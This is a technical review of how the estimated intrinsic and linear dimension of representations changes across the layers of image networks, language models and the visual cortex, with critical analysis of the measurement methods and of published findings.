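In many networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that such estimates do not follow the true intrinsic dimension even approximately, because a constant bias could not make a level or falling dimension appear to rise. The argument holds for convolutional image networks as long as the researcher records a layer's complete output and that output determines everything that comes later in the network.

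Even there, the theorem describes the limit as the radius of a ball shrinks to zero, while the points in a finite sample stay some distance apart. Suppose the harmonic code had 10,000 equal harmonics instead of five, and we sampled 1,000 random points from the circle. The fastest harmonic would go through about ten cycles between neighboring points. Almost all the points in the code would then be nearly the same distance from each other, and TwoNN would estimate a dimension far above 1, even though the code is still a one-dimensional curve. The map that produces this code is Lipschitz, with a very large $L$. A rise in the estimate can therefore reflect a real change in the point cloud at the scale of the sample, even though the intrinsic dimension has not risen.

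For text, the true intrinsic dimension is zero at every layer. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible texts form a list that one could in principle number one by one. The possible representations at any layer form such a list as well. Suppose that a representation $y$ occurs with probability $c>0$. Every ball around $y$ then contains at least that much probability, however small its radius, and so

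$$0\ \le\ \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log\nu(B(y,r))}{\log r}\ \le\ \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log c}{\log r}=0.$$

Digital images are also finite in number, but Schulte and Rügamer reply that pixels record light, which varies continuously, so the finite precision of an image file is a technical approximation. Words have no such continuum behind them, since nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The distinction is reasonable, though it depends on how one chooses to idealise the data and not on the data themselves. For language models it makes the theorem true but uninformative, because the true dimension is zero in every layer. An estimate that stayed at 50 through all the layers would be as wrong as one that rose to 50. Researchers who estimate dimension on text must therefore be measuring a property of the point cloud at the distances found in the sample.

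Even if we treated each token as having continuous coordinates, the theorem would not apply to the last-token representation, which most studies of language models use. A layer computes the last token's state using the previous layer's states at all earlier positions, so two texts can have identical last-token states at one layer and different ones at the next. There is therefore no map, Lipschitz or otherwise, from one layer's last-token representation to the next layer's.

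A text of two tokens is enough to show the consequence. Let the first position hold $(a,0)$ and the last hold $(0,b)$, with $a$ and $b$ free to vary independently. The last-token representation has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Now let the layer average the two positions and add the result to the last one:

$$(0,b)+\tfrac12\big[(a,0)+(0,b)\big]=\big(\tfrac12a,\ \tfrac32b\big).$$

The last-token representation now has an intrinsic dimension of 2, and the increase is real. The two positions taken together had two dimensions all along, so the theorem still holds for the whole sequence. In general, the final state is one part of the full set of states, which gives

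$$d_{\text{last token, layer }\ell}\ \le\ d_{\text{whole sequence, layer }\ell}\ \le\ d_{\text{whole sequence, input}}.$$

The last-token dimension can rise until it reaches the bound on the right, which may be very large for a text of 20 tokens. Neuroscientists have reason to expect similar growth when a brain area combines present input with memory. A central question in Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, is how a network's dynamics expand intrinsic dimension by generating variables absent from the immediate sensory input.

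Rising last-token profiles in three language models do not show a violation of the theorem, because attention draws on earlier positions. Schulte and Rügamer note this property of attention but still present the profiles as violations. The same objection applies to their vision transformers, for which they recorded the state of an extra position called the CLS token. This position starts from the same vector for every image, so its intrinsic dimension is zero at the input and must rise if the position is to carry any information about the image. Testing a transformer against the theorem would require measuring all positions jointly. For the 20-token texts and the models that Cheng and colleagues studied, that means a vector of 81,920 numbers per text at each layer.

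## Measurements on image networks

The layer-by-layer comparison of linear and intrinsic dimension in large networks began with *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019). The paper studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers, placed at intervals, shrink these maps by merging neighbouring positions.

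They began with VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into about 1,000 categories. They retrained its last layers on computer-generated pictures of 40 objects and analysed 1,440 of these pictures, 36 views of each object. The TwoNN estimate rose at the first pooling layer and then fell at every later stage. At the fourth pooling layer it was about 19, in an ambient space of about 100,000 dimensions. To check the estimates, they repeated them on random subsets of as few as 90 pictures. Neighbours lie farther apart in a smaller sample, so an estimate that stays the same across sample sizes doesn't depend much on the distance between neighbours. The estimates in the last layers were stable in this check.

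Ansuini and colleagues' main measurement covered 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets, which are deeper and have residual connections. They took 500 photographs from each of seven categories, five of them dog breeds, estimated the dimension of each category separately and averaged the results. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at 20 to 40% of the network's depth, then fell towards the output. AlexNet's estimate rose and fell much less. The researchers report that TwoNN underestimates dimensions above about 20, so the peaks are lower bounds and the profile's shape is more reliable than its height.

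In the output layer the estimate was often about ten, which is also roughly the number of binary digits needed to give each of 1,000 categories its own code ($2^{10}=1{,}024$). Ansuini and colleagues consider the estimate natural for this reason, but the match may well be a coincidence. A network could instead place the categories at 1,000 angles around a circle, which has one intrinsic dimension, and a linear readout could still pick out each category. The argument also concerns all the categories together, whereas the profile shows the dimension within a single category.

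### Two hundred directions and eighteen coordinates

Ansuini and colleagues measured linear dimensionality by scaling every unit to the same variance and counting the principal components needed to reach 90% of the total variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, this count was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate was about 18. In general, the count exceeded the TwoNN estimate by one or two orders of magnitude. Leaving the units unscaled made no qualitative difference.

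The researchers conclude that the representations lie on curved surfaces, partly because the eigenvalues fall off smoothly, with no gap between large and small ones. This is weak evidence, because a flat Gaussian cloud whose axes have gradually decreasing variances produces the same kind of spectrum.

Their control with artificial data is much better. They drew points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the last hidden layer of VGG-16, so the artificial cloud has the same spectrum as the real one, and therefore the same participation ratio, spectral entropy and explained-variance counts. They report that the TwoNN estimate was nonetheless two orders of magnitude higher for the artificial cloud and grew as they added points, while the estimate for the real cloud stayed low and stable. The two estimates would have been similar if they depended only on the covariance.

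The real cloud must therefore have structure that the covariance misses, but this structure need not be curvature. For example, a cloud could consist of 20 flat ten-dimensional pieces, each extending in directions perpendicular to all the others. It would span 200 linear dimensions, but TwoNN would return about 10. Training pushes categories apart, so a sample that mixes categories could plausibly have some of this geometry. The control does show that the representations do not lie in a single flat subspace of about 18 dimensions.

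A similar gap appears in the brain with a method that doesn't rely on neighbour distances. *A Nonlinear Information-Theoretic Approach Reveals the Low Dimensionality of Visual Neural Codes* describes recordings from at least 10,000 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The researchers split the neurons randomly in half, used neural networks to compress each half nonlinearly to a few numbers, and measured how the information shared between the halves changed with how many numbers they kept. The variance spectrum of the recordings decays gradually, but the information spectrum drops sharply, which the researchers interpret as an intrinsic dimension of about 10.

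### What training changes

A depth profile might reflect only the architecture, that is, the sizes and types of the layers. Ansuini and colleagues checked this by giving VGG-16 random weights. The profile of the 90% count looked much the same as in the trained network, but the TwoNN profile was nearly flat with random weights and had its hump only after training. They attribute the flat profile to layers of random weights acting roughly like rotations, which preserve distances and so keep the estimate about as low as it is at the input.

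On this evidence, the 90% count is a poor indicator of what a network has learned. The small sample may be part of the reason. With 500 photographs per category, the count can't exceed 499, even in a layer with 800,000 units, and two profiles that are both close to that limit will look alike. The comparison also covers only one linear summary in one network, so another summary or a larger sample might still separate trained from untrained networks.

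Training on random labels also changes the profile. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels. The network memorised the training set perfectly but did no better than chance on new digits. The TwoNN estimate fell towards the output when the labels were correct, but with shuffled labels it grew considerably in the second half of the network and nearly reached the ambient dimension in the output layer. This makes sense, because two almost identical sevens may now have different labels. The network can't merge them, so it has to preserve or enlarge small differences that a normal classifier would discard.

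Ansuini and colleagues also followed VGG-16 as it learned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. During training, the estimated dimension rose in the early and middle layers and fell in the last ones. In the last hidden layer it fell quickly and then rose slowly, without much overfitting. Ma and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that such an increase reveals when a network starts to memorise wrong labels. The new result shows that it is an unreliable sign of memorisation, at least in ordinary training.

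### Brightness and the initial rise

The small network trained on ordinary MNIST digits had no initial rise at all. Ansuini and colleagues suspected that photographs differ from digits in having strong variation that is irrelevant to the category, such as overall brightness, and that the first layers remove it. To test this, they added a random amount of brightness to each digit:

$$x_i\ \to\ x_i+\lambda\,\xi_i,$$

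where $\xi_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the same for every pixel of image $i$, and $\lambda=100$. The TwoNN estimate at the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered digits still classified 98% correctly, and its profile now rose before it fell.

The estimate fell from 13 to 3, although the true intrinsic dimension cannot have fallen, because the change gave every image an additional free parameter. The estimate fell because brightness now dominates the distances between images. An image's nearest neighbours are mostly images of nearly the same brightness, and at that range the cloud looks like a thick line. Levina and Bickel saw the same effect in their Gaussian cloud when they made its coordinates almost perfectly correlated.

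Linear dimension falls as well. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, each has a variance of at most 0.25, while the added brightness has a variance of $100^2/12\approx 833$ at every pixel. One principal component then holds more than 99.9% of the variance, so the participation ratio is close to 1 and the 90% and 99% counts are both exactly 1.

If the first layer subtracts the average brightness, the estimate returns to about 13 and every linear summary rises, even though the layer has only removed a coordinate. The initial rise in image networks can therefore be compatible with the theorem that no Lipschitz layer raises the true intrinsic dimension. The rise would then occur because the layer changes which differences between images are large.

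Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Similar reformatting of object manifolds across rat visual cortex*, found that information about luminosity declines through the layers of convolutional networks as the estimated intrinsic dimension rises, which fits this explanation. The MNIST experiment shows that removing brightness is enough to produce a rise in dimension, but not that brightness accounts for the whole increase to 100 or more in VGG and ResNet, since photographs contain many other strong correlations.

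### What a correlation over 14 networks can show

Ansuini and colleagues sampled about 2,000 training photographs from all ImageNet categories and estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer in each of the 14 networks. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152, the deepest network, to about 25 for AlexNet. The paper's most cited number is the 0.94 correlation between these estimates and top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the network's five best guesses do not include the right category. The researchers propose the estimate as a proxy for generalisation that requires no test images.

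Thirteen of the 14 networks belong to two families, and four of the VGG networks differ from the other four only in having batch normalisation, which rescales the units during training. The networks are therefore not independent draws from some population of networks. If they were, a standard calculation would put the correlation in that population between about 0.82 and 0.98, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Newer networks in the set also tend to be deeper and more accurate, so any property that changed steadily between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-152 in 2015 would correlate with the error.

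Among the five ResNets alone, the correlation was 0.99. The last hidden layer has 512 units in the two shallower ResNets and 2,048 in the three deeper ones, yet the deeper ones have the lower estimates. Ambient dimension therefore doesn't explain the trend among the ResNets. Depth might explain it, because the five networks differ in depth as well as in accuracy.

Ansuini and colleagues also held the architecture fixed, training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 different random starting points. The correlation between estimated dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They point out that the 50 networks differed little in accuracy, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Even so, the 0.94 correlation describes differences between architectures, as they acknowledge. It doesn't support choosing between two training runs of the same network by their estimated dimension, still less lowering the dimension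 to improve accuracy.

Test error can be high because a network fits its training images poorly or because a good fit doesn't carry over to new images. Only the second is a failure of generalisation, and a correlation between dimension and test error doesn't by itself show which of the two the dimension tracks.

### Local and global estimates

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found a rise and fall with a different pair of measures, called local and global dimension. Both estimate intrinsic dimension, so "global" does not mean linear here. The local estimate uses distances between nearest neighbours and comes from the paper by Facco and colleagues that introduced TwoNN. For the global estimate, they connect each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and measure the distance between any two points along these connections,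 which follows the surface instead of cutting through space. They then find the $d$ for which points on a $d$-dimensional sphere have the most similar distribution of distances.

The two estimates can differ because dimension can depend on scale. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper is three-dimensional at the scale of its thickness but two-dimensional at the scale of handwriting.

Recanatesi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, to 91% test accuracy, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 88%. Like Ansuini and colleagues in their main profiles, they measured each class separately and averaged the results. Both estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. They were on the order of ten, in layers with up to 25,088 units. Doubling the width of the intermediate layers in the clothing network raised its accuracy by 2.1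 percentage points but barely changed the dimensions, so the profile depends little on the number of units in a layer.

They also compared the estimates before and after individual operations. The rectifier raised the estimate by an average factor of 1.16, with a spread of ±0.19. That spread extends below 1, so their phrase "consistently increased" seems somewhat strong. Most of the compression happened in the multiplication by the weights.

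The two groups got different results on untrained networks. Ansuini and colleagues found a flat profile in VGG-16 with random weights, both on ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10. Recanatesi and colleagues found that the local estimate rose almost continuously through their untrained ResNet on CIFAR-10. Since both groups used CIFAR-10 and nearest-neighbour estimates, the difference probably comes from the architecture or from how the random weights were chosen. A flat profile therefore can't be assumed for untrained networks in general. Both groups found that training lowers the local estimate in the last layers. But training raised the global estimate in every layer of the ResNet, so whether training compresses the last layers depends on the scale at which dimensionality is measured.

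Recanatesi and colleagues propose that the compression comes from noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each update of the weights from a small batch of examples, so the updates fluctuate. As a simplified model, take a representation $h$ that a matrix $W$ turns into $c$ outputs, one per class, and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry of $W$. If $y$ is the correct output, the average squared error is

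$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y-(W+\sigma\Xi)h\|^2=\|y-Wh\|^2+c\,\sigma^2\|h\|^2,$$

where $\Xi$ is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term penalises large representations. Any part of $h$ that $W$ ignores adds to the penalty without improving the output, so training removes it. In a network without nonlinearities, what remains lies in the span of the rows of $W$, which has at most $c$ dimensions.

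Their simulations support the role of noise. When they added noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training, the dimension fell more steeply from layer to layer, and smaller batches had a similar effect. But the derivation concerns the linear span. Since a smaller span also limits the true intrinsic dimension, the model predicts that the two shrink together and doesn't explain why the linear dimension remains ten times higher. The prediction is less strict for networks with rectifiers, which can't output negative numbers, because the network may need extra directions to satisfy that constraint. Recanatesi and colleagues mention that linear methods greatly overestimate the dimension of the datasets, but they publish no layer-by-layer linear estimates to compare with their nonlinear ones.

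### Opposite movement in networks and a joint rise in the brain

*Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) gives the most direct example of linear and nonlinear dimension moving in opposite directions with depth. The study compares artificial networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of brain activity from people viewing natural images. The scans measure changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers computed both dimensions at successive layers of the networks and at successive stages of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition.

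In the brain, both linear and nonlinear dimension increased along the ventral stream. In most of the networks, linear dimension also increased, but only when the researchers used pooled features. Nonlinear dimension collapsed in the later layers. The two dimensions therefore moved in opposite directions in most networks only when layers were read out with pooling.

The shape of a convolutional network suggests why pooling matters so much. A layer with 64 channels and 12,544 positions has 802,816 units, and the same pattern at two positions counts as two separate directions in the full representation. Averaging each channel over all positions leaves 64 numbers, which describe how strongly each pattern occurs but not where. The sizes for the pooling layers of VGG-16 are as follows.

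| Layer | Channels | Positions | Ambient dimension, full | Ambient dimension, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 64 | 12,544 | 802,816 | 64 |
| Pooling 2 | 128 | 3,136 | 401,408 | 128 |
| Pooling 3 | 256 | 784 | 200,704 | 256 |
| Pooling 4 | 512 | 196 | 100,352 | 512 |
| Pooling 5 | 512 | 49 | 25,088 | 512 |

If all units varied independently with equal variance, then with unlimited images the participation ratio of the full representation would fall from 802,816 at the first pooling layer to 25,088 at the last, while that of the averaged representation would rise from 64 to 512. The units of a real network are far from independent, but its participation ratios cannot exceed these values. A rise in the linear dimensionality of the averaged representation may therefore reflect, at least in part, the designer's decision to give later layers more channels.

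Pooling also biases comparisons between networks and fMRI. A voxel averages over many neurons, but neurons in the early visual areas form a map of the visual field, so each voxel there responds mainly to one part of the image. Averaging a channel over the whole image discards this information about position. Pooling therefore seems a better match for late areas, whose neurons respond to larger parts of the image, than for early ones.

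A plausible explanation for the collapse of nonlinear dimension in classifiers is that they draw images of the same category together. Suppose a network sent all the images in each of 1,000 equally common categories to a single point per category, with the points equally far apart. The cloud would have 999 equal non-zero eigenvalues, and hence a participation ratio of 999, but its intrinsic dimension would be 0. A network that moves part of the way towards this arrangement gains linear dimension as the categories separate and loses intrinsic dimension as each one shrinks. The brain has no comparable reason to reduce everything it sees to one of 1,000 labels. If this explanation is right, networks trained without category labels should show a weaker collapse.

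The researchers regard the late layers as overly compressed and suggest that, as a possible consequence of the mismatch, networks lose some of the brain's ability to generalise flexibly to abstract features. Measuring dimension alone can't establish this loss. The evidence for the collapse also depends on the nonlinear estimates, which Schulte and Rügamer distrust, although under their theorem the true dimension can fall with depth.

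The linear rise in the brain is uncertain for a different reason. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) reports that the covariance spectrum of fMRI responses to thousands of natural images is consistent with a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. A power law has no cut-off, so a linear measure of dimension depends on how many components the data can resolve. For instance, if the $n$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/n$, the first 100 components have a participation ratio of about 16 and the first 10,000 have a ratio of about 58. If two areas have the same spectrum, the one with cleaner recordings could therefore seem to have a higher dimension.

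*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) confirms that this is a practical problem, since no earlier estimator of linear dimension is reliable with both small samples and noise. It also cites work in which linear dimension falls along the stages of convolutional networks and of the visual cortex, contrary to the fMRI result. The choice of images may explain some of the conflict, because the dimension within one category can fall while the dimension across all categories rises, as in the example with 1,000 points.

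Vision transformers would offer a cleaner test of the rise in linear dimension with depth. A standard vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector for each, with the same number of patches and the same vector length in every layer. If the average of these vectors gained linear dimension with depth, the shape of the layers could not be the reason. A researcher would still have to choose between measuring the full set of vectors and measuring their average.

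## Measurements on language models

Language models, like vision transformers, have layers of equal width, so changes in width can't explain a rise or fall in dimension. But studies of language models differ in which vectors they measure. A text of 20 tokens gives 20 vectors at each layer. Some researchers keep only the last vector, some average them, and others pool the vectors from all tokens of many texts. Two studies can therefore report different profiles and both be correct, because they measured different sets of vectors.

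### The hump in estimated intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of last-token representations in five language models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B). They took five separate samples of 10,000 excerpts from each of three corpora: a collection of novels, Wikipedia, and the Pile, which mixes web pages, code and papers. Each excerpt was 20 tokens long and cut at an arbitrary point, so its last token might not end a sentence.

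The estimated dimensionality was on the order of ten in all five models, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Four of the models had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. The peak in OPT came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All the models had a second peak near the output, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high.

The shape of the curve changed little under the researchers' checks. They chose the neighbour rank $k$ by eye, where the estimate levelled off, and used one value for all layers of a given model and corpus, most often 32. Halving or doubling $k$ hardly changed the curves. Excerpts of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT, the two models on which they tried that length. These checks show that the cloud has a stable geometry over a fair range of distances, but they do not connect the curve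 to the true intrinsic dimension, which is zero at every layer for text.

The hump also results from training, since untrained models have none. Across the published intermediate versions of Pythia, the estimate grew in all layers as training went on, and the profile became more peaked. For the earliest version, after 512 training steps, the estimate levelled off at $k=4$ on two of the three corpora, whereas most later versions needed $k=32$. Part of the comparison therefore mixes two distance ranges. But noise tends to inflate estimates at short range, which would make the early values too high and the measured growth too small.

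Larger models have higher peaks, but the peak did not grow in proportion to width in Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. These models have widths of 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120, and the peak rose much more from the 2.8 to the 6.9 billion model than from the 6.9 to the 12 billion model.

A hump also appears in a cloud of a different kind. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, recorded the hidden state at every token position of Wikipedia passages, which gave about 1,800 vectors per layer, and applied both TwoNN and MLE. In all six models the estimate rose towards the middle layers and fell towards the output. (Mabrok calls this an hourglass, although an hourglass is narrowest in the middle.)

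| Model | Width | TwoNN, peak | MLE, peak | MLE, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Mabrok stresses how little the TwoNN peaks vary between models. The MLE peaks vary more, with the larger model in each family peaking 10 to 17% higher than the smaller one. Part of the agreement may also come from the small sample. With only 1,800 points, neighbour methods tend to underestimate dimensions in this range, and they underestimate higher dimensions more, which brings different values closer together. The tokens are also not independent, because many share a passage.

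The profile also depends on where in the layer the vector is taken. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and applied the estimators MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE to the vectors at the last token of each prompt. Each transformer layer ends with a small feed-forward network called the MLP. The layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs, while the residual stream changed more gradually.

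The dimension of the MLP outputs describes only what a layer adds to the residual stream. If an MLP added the same vector to every text's representation, its outputs would have dimension 0, but the representations in the residual stream would all shift by that vector and keep the same dimension. Cheng and colleagues measured the residual stream, so the fall they found in late layers is in the dimension of the representation that the next layer receives.

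### The evidence for an abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues call the main peak an abstraction phase, mainly because of what probes can predict from the representations there. A probe is a small network trained to predict some property of a sentence from its representation, and they trained probes at every layer. Two probes predicted superficial properties, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 listed words it contained. The others were trained to detect swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb that didn't fit.

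Accuracy on sentence length dropped sharply from the start of the peak or slightly before it. Word content became harder to decode in the early layers and easier again after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a particular word. On the three tests of syntax and meaning, accuracy reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. The same was true of linear classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or harmless.

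OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models, and the drop in probe accuracy on sentence length and the gain on syntax and meaning come later too. If depth alone determined probe accuracy, these changes should have occurred at about the same layers as in the other models, though OPT is only one model out of five. After the peak, accuracy on syntax and meaning stays high while the estimated dimension falls, so probes don't need a high-dimensional representation to detect these properties. The changes in accuracy are associated with the rise in dimension, and the researchers call for experiments that constrain a layer's dimension to establish a causal link.

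Their second argument compares neighbourhoods. Take two representations $A$ and $B$ of the same $N$ texts, from two layers or from two models. For each text, find its nearest neighbour in $A$ and look up that neighbour's rank in $B$, where rank 1 means nearest. The information imbalance is the average rank, rescaled:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\ r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}.$$

It is close to 0 if neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and about 1 if the neighbours in $A$ are no closer in $B$ than texts picked at random.

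At the peak, $\Delta$ towards the first layer is high, so texts that are neighbours at the peak were far apart at the input. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers have moved away from the initial representation and hold higher-level information, which slightly overstates what the result shows. Near the input, the last-token representation depends almost entirely on the last token, because attention has added little information from the earlier ones. Two excerpts that both end in "the" are neighbours at the input whatever came before. A high $\Delta$ therefore shows that neighbours at the peak no longer share their final word, which could happen as soon as the layer takes account of the other 19 words, even superficially.

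The comparison between models is more persuasive. Peak layers of different models have low $\Delta$ between them, although the models differ in training data and design details. Pythia and OPT have the highest peaks, and their neighbourhoods predict those of the other models better than the other models' neighbourhoods predict theirs. The threshold for "low" was 0.1, which for 10,000 texts means that a nearest neighbour in one model ranks on average among the nearest 500 in the other. This is far better than chance, but the neighbourhoods are still far from identical. Low values also occurred outside the peaks. The researchers tried three other similarity measures, but only one gave interpretable results, which broadly agreed with $\Delta$.

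They also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, the layer where the peak starts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal, the model's average error in predicting the next token ($p=0.01$). Peak height correlated more weakly with surprisal (−0.46, $p=0.09$). But the 15 points come from only five models, and each model's peak starts at nearly the same layer on all three corpora, so the points are not independent. With five independent points, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to reach the 5% level in a two-sided test. The link between an early peak and good prediction is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would take many more models.

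### Meaning at the peak or in the valley

An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about where meaning appears. It measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of image and protein transformers, with a preliminary analysis of one language model on one dataset. According to Cheng and colleagues, the study also found an early peak, then a valley and a less consistent second peak, but located the crucial semantic information in the valley.

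Cheng and colleagues point out that Valeriani and colleagues averaged over the tokens of a sequence and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier, whereas they themselves trained a probe on the last token.

The second difference could explain the disagreement by itself. Suppose one coordinate is 0.2 for texts with a certain meaning and −0.2 for the rest, while 30 other coordinates vary independently with a variance of 1. A trained probe learns to use the first coordinate and makes no errors. A nearest-neighbour classifier does hardly better than guessing, because the other 30 coordinates mostly determine which texts are close. If a later layer removes 28 of those 30, the estimated dimension falls to about 2 and nearly all of a text's nearest neighbours share its meaning. The nearest-neighbour classifier then becomes accurate, although the trained probe's accuracy hasn't changed.

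On this account, meaning becomes available at the peak and begins to dominate distances in the valley, so both groups could be right. If so, the two kinds of classifier should reach their best accuracy at different depths when applied to the same vectors from the same language model, which researchers could test.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, associate abstraction with low dimension in the middle layers. They had Qwen3 solve arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and recorded the last position's hidden state each time the model produced a token. The MLE estimate of dimension decreased in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues and Mabrok find a hump.

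To test for abstraction, Zhang and colleagues used four-word patterns such as ABBA, which "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow. They trained a classifier to identify the pattern from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on another vocabulary with no words in common. It transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to decode. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent the pattern independently of the words. The result is less closely connected to the fall in dimension, because the classifiers used what each layer adds to the residual stream for artificial sequences, while the dimension was measured on the residual stream itself during arithmetic.

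The sampling may explain the contrary profile. Successive steps of one solution are about the same problem, so their states may well be nearest neighbours in layers that represent the context. The point cloud would then consist of one strand per problem, each with a low dimension regardless of how abstract its content is. Cheng and colleagues used separate excerpts, which can't form such strands. Repeating the measurement with only one step per problem would show whether the dip remains.

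### A valley made by the first token

Linear measures often dip in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues estimated a high intrinsic dimension. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) calls this dip a compression valley and credits the observation to Skean and colleagues (2025). The measure is a matrix-based entropy, which has the same formula as the spectral entropy but is computed on the tokens within one text, without subtracting their mean. The shares are $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, where $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the singular values of a matrix with one row for each token. In six models that read GSM8K problems, the entropy dropped in the middle layers and recovered later.

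The drop coincides with unusual behaviour at the first token, which in many models is a special marker placed at the start of every text. In certain layers, a few of this token's activations become enormous, and researchers call these massive activations. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to this token, although it carries no meaning. This is called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* presents the massive activations as the cause of the sinks and the main cause of the valley.

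A single token with a very long vector can make the entropy of the full matrix low. For example, a text might have 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular to each other, the first with length 100 and the other 99 with length 1. The first token then supplies $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 99%, of the sum of squares, and the exponential of the entropy is about 1.1. Without the first token, it would be 99. The other 99 vectors are the same in both cases, so the low entropy of the full matrix is no sign that the layer has compressed the text.

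*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and becomes nearly the same for every input, so the first-token states of different texts collapse into a low-dimensional subspace.

The peak reported by Cheng and colleagues and the dip reported by Skean and colleagues therefore do not show that intrinsic dimension rises where linear dimension falls. Cheng and colleagues measure the last tokens of 10,000 texts, leaving out the first tokens, while Skean and colleagues measure the tokens of a single text, including the first. Even a linear measure could rise in the middle layers if someone computed it on the last tokens of many texts.

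### What a dominant direction does to each measure

Very large activations affect other measures besides this entropy. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares the largest activations with the explained-variance count at different depths. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where single activations reach about 8,000, and in versions of GPT-2, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, where activations peak at only 30 or 40, in the last layers, explaining the same shares takes hundreds of components at every depth.

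The linear dimensions of two models can differ by a factor of 100, while Mabrok's six TwoNN peaks all lie within 15% of each other. How a large activation varies across the point cloud determines whether it changes neighbour-based estimates. Suppose the token representations from many texts vary along 20 directions with a variance of 1 in each, which gives a participation ratio of 20, and one further unit takes very large values.

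If that unit equals 1,000 for every token, centring the data (subtracting the mean) removes it, and the participation ratio is still 20. Without centring, the ratio would be just above 1. Centring does not affect the neighbour methods.

If the unit equals 1,000 for one token in a hundred and 0 for the rest, centring doesn't help. The unit has a variance of $0.01\times0.99\times1{,}000^2=9{,}900$, and the participation ratio is

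$$\frac{(9{,}900+20)^2}{9{,}900^2+20}\approx 1.004.$$

The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are still ordinary tokens at the same distances, so TwoNN still returns roughly 20. Even if the exceptional tokens differed from each other along only one direction, they would raise the average of $\log\mu$ from 0.05 to 0.0595 and lower the estimate to about 17.

If every token instead has its own value on the large unit, spread over a range of thousands, the participation ratio is again close to 1, but the neighbour estimate also falls, as it did when Ansuini and colleagues added random brightness to handwritten digits. A dominant direction therefore lowers the participation ratio with the least effect on the neighbour estimate when it sets a small group of points apart from the others, as the massive activations of first tokens do.

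In many samples the concentration is milder. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) drew 2,048 tokens at random from the first 100 tokens of 100 prompts and centred them. The unit with the largest variance held about 9% of the total on average (1% to 17% across models), and the five largest held about 19%. Even this concentration limits the participation ratio, because the leading principal component has at least as much variance as any single unit. The ratio is below $1/0.17^2\approx35$ when one unit holds 17% of the variance, and below about 123 when it holds 9%.

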